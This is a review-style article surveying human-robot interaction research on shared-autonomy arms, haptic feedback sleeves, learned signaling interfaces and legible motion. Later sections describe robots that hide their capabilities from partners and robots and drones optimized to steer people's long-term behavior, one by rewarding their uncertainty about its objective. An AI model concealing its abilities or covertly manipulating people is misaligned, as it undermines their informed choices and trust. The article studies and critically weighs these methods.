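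The discriminator can still be wrong. Suppose the designer has capped $\beta$ at 0.6, and the robot has full confidence that the person wants a familiar goal when the person actually wants a new one 10 cm away. If the person's command weakens as the arm approaches the new goal, as Jonnavittula and colleagues assume in their analysis, the arm stops 6 cm short of it, where the two commands balance. A lower cap would reduce this error, but the robot would also help less. The discriminator can distinguish goals more easily when they are farther apart. The lab has also designed assistive motions that reveal the robot's guess, so that a person can notice a mistake early.

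Ten non-disabled people from the Virginia Tech community took part in the first study. They began with two goals the robot already knew, a notepad and a roll of tape. SARI reduced their effort compared with unassisted control, and their effort did not differ significantly from that with an established method that infers the goal from a list ($p=0.370$ and $0.203$). They then did two tasks the robot had not seen before, reaching for a cup and opening a drawer, nine times each. The researchers retrained SARI after every three attempts. After six attempts, opening the drawer took significantly less steering than without assistance ($t(29)=10.5$, $p<0.001$).

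Jonnavittula and colleagues left the list-based method out of the second comparison and used one example to show why. In that example, the robot inferred that the person wanted the notepad next to the drawer, and the arm got stuck between the person's commands and its own. A single example does not show how often this problem happens.

Learning the new tasks did not detectably reduce SARI's help with the old goals. But in a separate experiment with a simulated user and up to eight kitchen skills, performance declined as the number of skills grew. The arm passes through similar positions when pushing a bowl and stabbing fruit, so the robot can confuse the two. That could become a problem for someone who uses the same arm for years.

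A second study with non-disabled participants covered pouring, stirring and dropping a lemon into a pan, and a pilot test involved one disabled adult who regularly uses a wheelchair-mounted arm. Jonnavittula and colleagues conclude from the three studies that SARI matches existing methods on known tasks and outperforms them on new ones, though nearly all of the evidence comes from people who do not need such an arm.

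With SARI, a person selects a task by starting to do it, while *PECAN* (Losey, 2024) describes a system that lets them select it directly on a screen. One encoder sorts demonstrations into separate tasks, and another arranges them by style along a continuous scale. Someone who clicks on a defensive driving style gets it whether the car is slowing down, passing or merging, without having to correct each maneuver. In user studies, people preferred this to giving feedback on individual behaviors, particularly once they were familiar with it. However, users can choose only tasks that appear in the demonstrations, and driving is quite different from controlling a robot arm during a meal.

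### Goals that change with the scene

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* uses a language model to guess what a robot's user wants to do. A robot that has never seen its user open the oven may still be able to guess that someone holding a tray of food wants to open it. Mengxue Fu, Ethan Xu, Sam Iyer-Singh, Yinlong Dai and Losey at Virginia Tech wrote the September 2026 paper with Michael Hagenow at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with NSF funding. Like Language Movement Primitives, the system draws on a language model's general knowledge of household tasks, but here a person steers the robot throughout.

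It works as a particle filter, a standard method of tracking something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses. The hidden quantity is the person's goal, and each guess, or particle, pairs an action with an object, such as "open the oven". Earlier methods fixed the set of guesses at the start and changed only their weights, but Fu and colleagues also replace the guesses as the scene changes.

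To propose goals, the language model receives a written description of the scene and a list of the goals the person has already completed or rejected. Several copies of the request run in parallel, and the system groups answers that mean the same thing. It stops reading answers when

$$1-\frac{\text{number of goals proposed only once}}{\text{number of proposals}}\ge 0.95.$$

If one goal appears only once in 20 proposals, the result is exactly 0.95. The system drops that goal and keeps the others, with starting weights proportional to how often the model proposed them. A cluttered table produces many different answers, so the list is longer.

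The person's joystick inputs then change the weights. For each goal, the robot computes the motion it would make and compares its direction with the person's command. The better the match, the higher the likelihood of that command given that goal. The new weight is the old weight times the likelihood, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

Suppose "open the oven" and "pick up the sponge" each have a weight of 0.5, and the person's input has a likelihood of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing these by their sum gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The robot does not help yet, because a weight has to exceed 0.8. After another input with the same likelihoods, the weights are about 0.94 and 0.06, and the robot starts helping. The system caps each weight at 0.95 to keep the robot from becoming overconfident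 in one goal. If the person's command points away from the motion for every goal, the robot gives no help, and the language model can use that failure in its next proposals.

When the robot does help, it contributes little:

$$a=0.1\,a_R+0.9\,a_H.$$

Because the robot's share is small, the person can override it at any time. If they release the joystick, $a_H$ is zero, but the robot's share can still move the arm toward the goal. The person always decides when to open and close the gripper.

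The language model writes a short program, or skill, for each goal, and these skills produce the robot's part of the motion. After the person completes a goal, the robot reduces the recorded path to a few waypoints, which the language model uses to write a new skill or revise an old one. The language model can name a sensible goal and write code that roughly achieves it, but the code makes small movement errors that a person has to correct. These errors are the main reason Fu and colleagues still consider human intervention essential.

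Twelve people from the campus community, half of them with robot experience, tested the system in three tabletop scenes. The paper mentions no disabled participants. The researchers compared their system with direct joystick control and two other systems, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS blends the person's commands with those of π0.5, the pretrained robot model, and the person tells it the goal aloud. CASPER uses a pretrained model to predict the goal and then automates the whole task. For the first two scenes, the researchers gave CASPER and their own system a library of relevant skills and fine-tuned SAPS on ten demonstrations of each task. None of the systems had this preparation for the third scene.

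In the first two scenes the new system succeeded more often and took less total time than SAPS and CASPER. In the third, its success rate reached 100% by the third attempt, compared with about 67% for SAPS. But participants repeated that scene only with the new system, so some of the improvement may come from their own practice. On the first attempt the skill library was empty, so the system could propose the right goal but had no skill for reaching it, and participants had to steer through the entire task. This qualifies the paper's suggestion that the system can help with tasks it has never seen.

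Direct control was the hardest method to beat. Fu and colleagues' system reduced the time participants spent moving the joystick or pressing a button, but total time and success were about the same as with direct control. Eleven of the twelve participants still preferred the new system, and eight liked SAPS least, some because it "often resisted their inputs". The researchers put printed markers on the objects so that the robot could identify them reliably, whereas in a real kitchen identifying objects would be a likely source of errors.

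*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a system from KU Leuven in Belgium, divides the work differently. The user says the goal aloud, and π0.5 moves the arm without extra training. The researchers found that the model usually interprets the task correctly but fails at the moment of contact. When the wrist camera shows an object close by and π0.5 is about to open or close the gripper, the system prompts the user to take over with the joystick. The user's command then steers the model as it generates its next movements, which gave shorter paths than averaging the user's and model's commands afterward.

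Seventeen non-disabled novices used Assistron to rearrange a table in five steps, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup.

| Control | Average time | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 305.9 s | 96.3% |
| Assistron | 324.5 s | 91.3% |
| π0.5 with spoken commands | reached the 7-minute limit | 13.7% |

People gave Assistron input, by joystick or voice, for 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds. They reported less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone, but also less trust. The tasks differed too much to rank Assistron against the Virginia Tech system. In both studies, people steered less with assistance but didn't finish faster, and they controlled the grasp themselves. Less steering may matter more than a faster finish to someone who tires quickly, but neither study tested this with disabled users.

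### A better spoon

In his review, Losey also argues that better hardware can make a task easier and so reduce what a robot has to learn. A robot that feeds someone with an ordinary spoon must get the spoon under the food and keep it steady until it reaches the person's mouth. Maya Keely, Heramb Nemlekar and colleagues, including Losey, built the Kiri-Spoon, a utensil that needs less precision. It has the shape of a normal spoon but contains a kirigami structure, a sheet with a pattern of cuts that let it change shape. When the robot actuates it, the sheet curves into a bowl that closes around the food, which makes the food easier to pick up and harder to spill.

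Losey reports that, in case studies with stakeholders, the Kiri-Spoon improved the experience of eating with a robot's help. The review gives no figures and does not state how many of the stakeholders needed help with eating, so it supports the design but does not show how much the spoon helps. The lab applied the same reasoning to its grippers for food processing, which combine rigid fingers with soft adhesive surfaces and have picked up objects ranging from a 2-milligram piece of lead to a 2-kilogram stack of paper.

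Specialized hardware lacks some of the generality that makes a learning robot attractive. A Kiri-Spoon cannot open a drawer, and an arm that uses one still has to find the food and bring it to the person. But people eat several times a day, so a tool that only helps with eating can be worth having.

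## Showing what the robot has learned and adapting over time

Someone who uses the same robot arm at every meal will judge what it has learned mostly by watching it move, which can be misleading. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) examined 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, scripted gaze and responses made a robot appear to be learning when it was not, and people exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing for no benefit. A robot may also learn continuously without its teacher noticing until its behavior visibly changes.

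To concentrate on what the robot has not learned, teachers need a signal they can understand while their hands are on the arm.

### A display under the teacher's hand

*Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with Laura Blumenschein's group at Purdue University, describes an inflatable sleeve on the part of the robot arm that the teacher already holds. A screen could also show what the robot has learned, but the teacher would have to look away from the task. The sleeve is made of plastic tubing heat-sealed into small square cells, and its pressure can rise from 1 to 3 psi in 0.72 seconds.

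The pressure represents the robot's uncertainty. According to Losey, the robot trains several policies on the same demonstrations and compares the actions they output for the current situation. The sleeve deflates if all the actions move the hand left at about the same speed, and inflates if one moves it left, another moves it right and a third stops it.

The researchers tested how finely people can feel these changes by having ten people compare pairs of pressures on a stationary pipe. Around 2 psi, participants could just detect a difference of 0.23 psi on average. The teaching experiment used 1 psi for no uncertainty and 3 psi for complete uncertainty, so this difference represents a change in uncertainty of about 11 percentage points. But people in a follow-up test took about 25 seconds to compare each pair, far longer than a teacher can spend on one point in a movement. The sleeve is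 therefore better for showing roughly where the robot is uncertain than for showing exact levels.

In the teaching experiment, ten people from the Virginia Tech community guided a robot arm through three tasks, moving objects around a table and drawers. The researchers had trained the robot on five expert demonstrations of each task, with either the beginning or the end removed, so they knew which part was missing. Each participant guided the arm through the whole task once, used the feedback to work out where the robot was uncertain, and then demonstrated only that part. They did this with the sleeve on the arm, with the sleeve lying on the table, and with a percentage on a screen.

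With the sleeve on the arm, people spent less time on the second demonstration and reduced the robot's uncertainty more than with either alternative (all $p<0.05$). They also targeted the missing part more accurately than with the sleeve on the table, but the difference from the screen was not significant ($p=0.287$). The screen may have been almost as good at showing people where the gap was, and the sleeve's main advantage may have been that they could keep their attention on the arm.

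The experiment measured improvement by the robot's confidence, which can differ from its success at the task. If every demonstration contains the same mistake, the policies will probably all reproduce it and the sleeve will stay flat. People's expectations can also make the signal harder to interpret. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), the first report of the experiment, notes that some participants did not expect the robot to need help with the opening steps. One asked how it could be confused so early.

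A later version has three rings that inflate separately, so the robot can signal uncertainty about different features of the task. People identified the signals with 94.5% accuracy. When teaching, they did better with all three signals close together under the hand than spread along the arm.

### Signals that adapt to the user

The sleeve's designers decided in advance that more pressure would mean more uncertainty. Other information has no obvious code, and people may interpret the same light or sound differently. In Christie and Losey's *LIMIT* (2023), short for Learning Interfaces to Maximize Information Transfer, the interface develops a code with each user.

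The method assumes that if a signal is informative, the person's actions will vary with whatever the interface is trying to convey. Christie and Losey measure this with mutual information,

$$I(a;\theta\mid s)=H(a\mid s)-H(a\mid s,\theta),$$

where $a$ is the person's action, $s$ is the situation and $\theta$ is information that only the interface has. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To apply this to teaching, Losey lets $\theta$ be the robot's learned weights.

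When a robot is learning to make coffee, its teacher could next demonstrate fetching the cup, placing it, pressing the button or adding milk. If all four are equally likely, an observer's uncertainty about the teacher's choice is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If the robot's signals have made clear to the teacher what it has learned, an observer who also knows this can rule out the steps that need no more teaching. If that always leaves two equally likely choices, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is $2-1=1$ bit. With a meaningless signal, the teacher's choice would not depend on what the robot had learned, so the mutual information would be zero.

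An interface cannot calculate this exactly, because it does not know how the person will respond to each signal. LIMIT trains three neural networks instead. $\mathcal R$ chooses a signal, $\mathcal H$ predicts the person's response to it, and $\Delta$ tries to recover the hidden information from the predicted behavior $\tau$. Together they minimize

$$\sum\|a-\mathcal H(s,\mathcal R(s,\theta))\|^2+\sum\|\theta-\Delta(\tau)\|^2.$$

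The first term keeps the predictions close to what the person did. The second favors signals that lead to different behavior for different values of $\theta$. Training gives more weight to recent data because people change how they interpret the signals.

The interface has no information about what the person is trying to do. When helping someone find a lost phone, it might use blue for right and red for left while the person assumes the reverse. The mutual information would be high even though the person walked the wrong way every time. Christie and Losey rely on the person to notice the mistake and switch.

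Eleven people tested LIMIT with lights that guided them to a spot in a room, and with musical notes and inflatable bags that helped them position a robot arm. The comparison method had an advantage because it was given the task and searched for signals that improved the person's score. With the lights, people still ended up closer to the target using LIMIT ($t(109)=3.02$, $p<0.05$). With the notes and the bags, accuracy did not differ significantly, but people finished sooner and took a more direct route with LIMIT. In a separate online test, 37 people guessed a phone's location from two colored bars. They were more accurate with signals that LIMIT had learned beforehand than with a random code.

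None of these tests involved telling a teacher what a robot had learned. The hidden information was one to three numbers, such as a location, and participants saw the right answer after every attempt. A neural network has thousands of weights, and the person teaching it has no right answer to check against. The experiments show that people and an interface can develop a code together, but they don't show that the code can convey something as complicated as a policy.

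Christie and Losey also point out that LIMIT can encourage unnecessary reactions. A driver should usually keep going straight when a pedestrian walks along the opposite sidewalk, but an interface that maximizes mutual information may learn to make the driver slow down. They suggest adding the person's task to the training objective, but LIMIT would then lose the advantage of not requiring information about the task.

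### Motion and questions

A robot can also communicate without a display by changing how it moves. But the same movement has to complete the task, and a path that makes the robot's goal obvious is often longer. Losey's lab limits how much performance the robot can give up and makes the motion as revealing as possible within that limit.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a study from China, apply a similar idea to joystick control. When a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, a user cannot tell which one the robot is helping them reach. The researchers score how clearly a motion $a$ indicates the inferred goal $\theta^*$ by

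$$\log\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta^*)-\log\max_{\theta\neq\theta^*}\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the probability that a person with a given goal would make that motion. If moving straight ahead has a probability of 0.30 for the tissue and 0.28 for the cup, the score is only 0.07. If veering to one side has probabilities of 0.24 and 0.06, the score is 1.39. The robot adds a weighted version of this score to a measure of progress and picks the motion with the highest total.

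In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real arm, users understood the robot's guess better and steered less than with standard shared autonomy. Understanding the guess matters in this system because the robot takes full control when the user releases the joystick.

A robot's questions can also reveal what it has learned. A robot that learns from preferences may be unsure how high to carry a cup. According to Losey, it can ask the person to choose between two paths with an exaggerated difference in height. The robot learns from the answer, and the question shows the person what the robot is unsure about.

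### When communication costs too much

Exaggerated movements take time, and people need more time to interpret them. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) look for cases where such movements are not worthwhile. They consider a person who shares a goal with a robot but does not know how capable it is. They have industrial work in mind, and the lab has prototyped robots that detect and cut meat alongside human workers.

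In the researchers' simplest example, a person and a robot move together along a line toward one of two blocks. The near block, at position 0, is worth 1 point, and the far block, at position 2, is worth 2. A capable robot can move in either direction, but a limited robot can only move toward the near block. The pair starts at 0.6 and has five steps. In each step, the person can move 0.2 and the robot moves 0.1.

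The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. The far block is worth 2 points, but the pair can reach it only if the robot is capable, so always heading for it earns an average of $0.2\times2=0.4$ points. Heading for the near block earns 1 point with either robot. A capable robot could reveal itself by moving toward the far block, but this helps only if the person understands in time to act on it. In the researchers' solution, the capable robot moves toward the near block just as a limited one would, and the person never learns which robot it was. In their simulations, hiding the robot's ability was more often the best policy when interactions were short or the person learned slowly.

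Thirteen people then took turns with a robot arm to build towers of blocks. One type of robot could lift any block and the other only the small ones. When the robot chose blocks that revealed its ability, people identified its type correctly 75% of the time. When it hid its ability, they were right 48% of the time, which is about chance, but they earned higher scores ($p<0.001$). They had no clear preference between the two behaviors ($p=0.63$). Thirty people who shared control of a simulated car online also scored higher with a partner that hid its ability ($t(179)=2.62$, $p<0.05$).

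The scoring probably explains much of the tower result. The pair gained 0.5 points for choosing matching blocks and lost 0.5 for choosing different ones, while a taller block added only 0.1. A robot that hid its ability chose the same block whether it was capable or limited, so people could predict and match its choices more easily, even without knowing what it could do. The case for feedback during teaching is stronger, because a teacher usually gives several demonstrations and can use what they learn from one in the next.

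### Partners who change

SARI, the lab's system for shared control, relied on people repeating the same tasks. *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), which Parekh, Habibian and Losey published in 2022, is designed for partners whose strategy changes from one encounter to the next. Losey explains that in this line of work, an encoder compresses the history of an encounter into a point in a latent space. A decoder then uses that point to predict the reward for the robot's next behavior. For example, a driver who yields and one who speeds up lead to different rewards, so the point comes to represent the partner's strategy. The robot updates the point after each encounter and uses it to choose its next motion.

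If a robot can predict how its behavior will change a partner's strategy, it can also try to cause a change that benefits the robot. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines a robot's policy as influential if it changes how a person behaves and increases the robot's expected reward. Bajcsy, Losey's collaborator on the corrections work, was also part of the team.

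They first tested an existing method in which a simulated car earned reward for slowing a human driver without crashing. The car assumed the driver would always respond to its actions in whatever way maximized the driver's own score. Forty-five people took part online, choosing whether to yield or try to pass in 36 encounters on highways, at intersections and in roundabouts. Participants passed more often by the end than at the start ($Z=-5.798$, $p<0.001$). The change was not significant in the roundabouts, where people rarely yielded even at the start.

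Ten other people, who drove with a steering wheel and pedals, also got farther along the road in their final encounters than in their first ($t(29)=-5.952$, $p<0.001$). All ten had practiced without the other car until they drove at an expert level, so better driving skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The researchers' remedy is to model how today's action changes tomorrow's response:

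$$a_H^t=\pi_H(s^t,z^t),$$

$$z^{t+1}=g_s(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,z^t,\phi^t),$$

$$\phi^{t+1}=g_l(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,\phi^t).$$

Here $z$ is the person's current strategy, such as defensive driving, and $\phi$ is the rule by which that strategy changes. The rule might start as "slow down when the car merges in front of me" and, after several merges, become "speed up so that it can't." Unlike methods such as RILI, which leave $\phi$ fixed, this framework lets the robot's behavior change it. The robot cannot observe $z$ or $\phi$, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and chooses actions based on their expected reward over the whole series of encounters. For example, it may merge less often now so that merging still works later.

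In one simulation, the driver became more aggressive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. Over 100 encounters, the new method slowed this driver more and caused fewer collisions than the old method. But this was an easier test than one with real people, because the robot's model already included the two roles the simulated driver switched between.

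Eleven people walked back and forth across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Solving the full problem can take too much computation, so the researchers used an approximation that looks one step ahead and gives the drone extra reward for keeping people uncertain about its objective. The drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. Over 25 crossings, this drone spent less time backing away from people than one using the old method ($t(327)=13.02$, $p<0.001$).

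Twenty people then drove alongside a simulated car that used a near-exact solution of the framework. They had 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each of three methods: the new one, the old one, and the old one with random noise in the car's actions. In both settings, the new method held drivers back more than either alternative ($p<0.001$), so unpredictability alone does not explain its success. It also caused fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy version on the highway. Participants found the car using the new method the hardest to predict and felt they changed their own behavior most in response to it.

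### Steering people openly

Sagheb and colleagues warn that unregulated influence will harm people. Cars that keep merging in front of drivers may make those drivers more aggressive, and the researchers note that recommendation systems have already changed people's long-term preferences, often in ways that harm them. They argue that robots will inevitably influence the people around them, so designers should model and control the long-term effects.

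A better model helps a designer avoid unwanted side effects, but it does not protect people from the designer's goal. The framework maximizes whatever reward the designer gives the robot, and the person's interests count only if the designer includes them. In the driving study, participants earned points for making progress and the car earned reward for holding them back, which may be justified when someone is speeding. The drone earned reward for crossing the room quickly without a collision, so its success meant that people waited for it.

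The studies also covered at most 30 consecutive encounters in each setting, with one robot and one person at a time. They did not measure whether people became more aggressive over months of driving, the kind of harm the researchers warn about.

A robot can influence people without secrecy. The inflatable sleeve fits the researchers' definition of influence because it changes what people teach and improves what the robot learns, and it works because the teacher understands the signal. The drone's method does depend on secrecy, since its objective directly rewards people's uncertainty about what the drone is trying to do.

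Whether a robot benefits from revealing what it has learned or plans to do depends largely on whether the person shares its goal. A teacher who discovers what a robot has not learned can help it, while a driver who discovers a car's plan can use it to get past. The tower-building robots are a partial exception because they did better by hiding their ability from people who shared their goal. But revealing that ability made the tower worse because the robots did so through their choice of blocks. A label on the robot could have given people the same information without affecting the tower.

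A useful experiment would be to tell some drivers the car's objective and see whether the car can still slow them down. None of the influence studies made this comparison. Drivers slow down for a marked police car even though they know why it is there, and a robot that could still influence people who knew its objective would be easier to defend.
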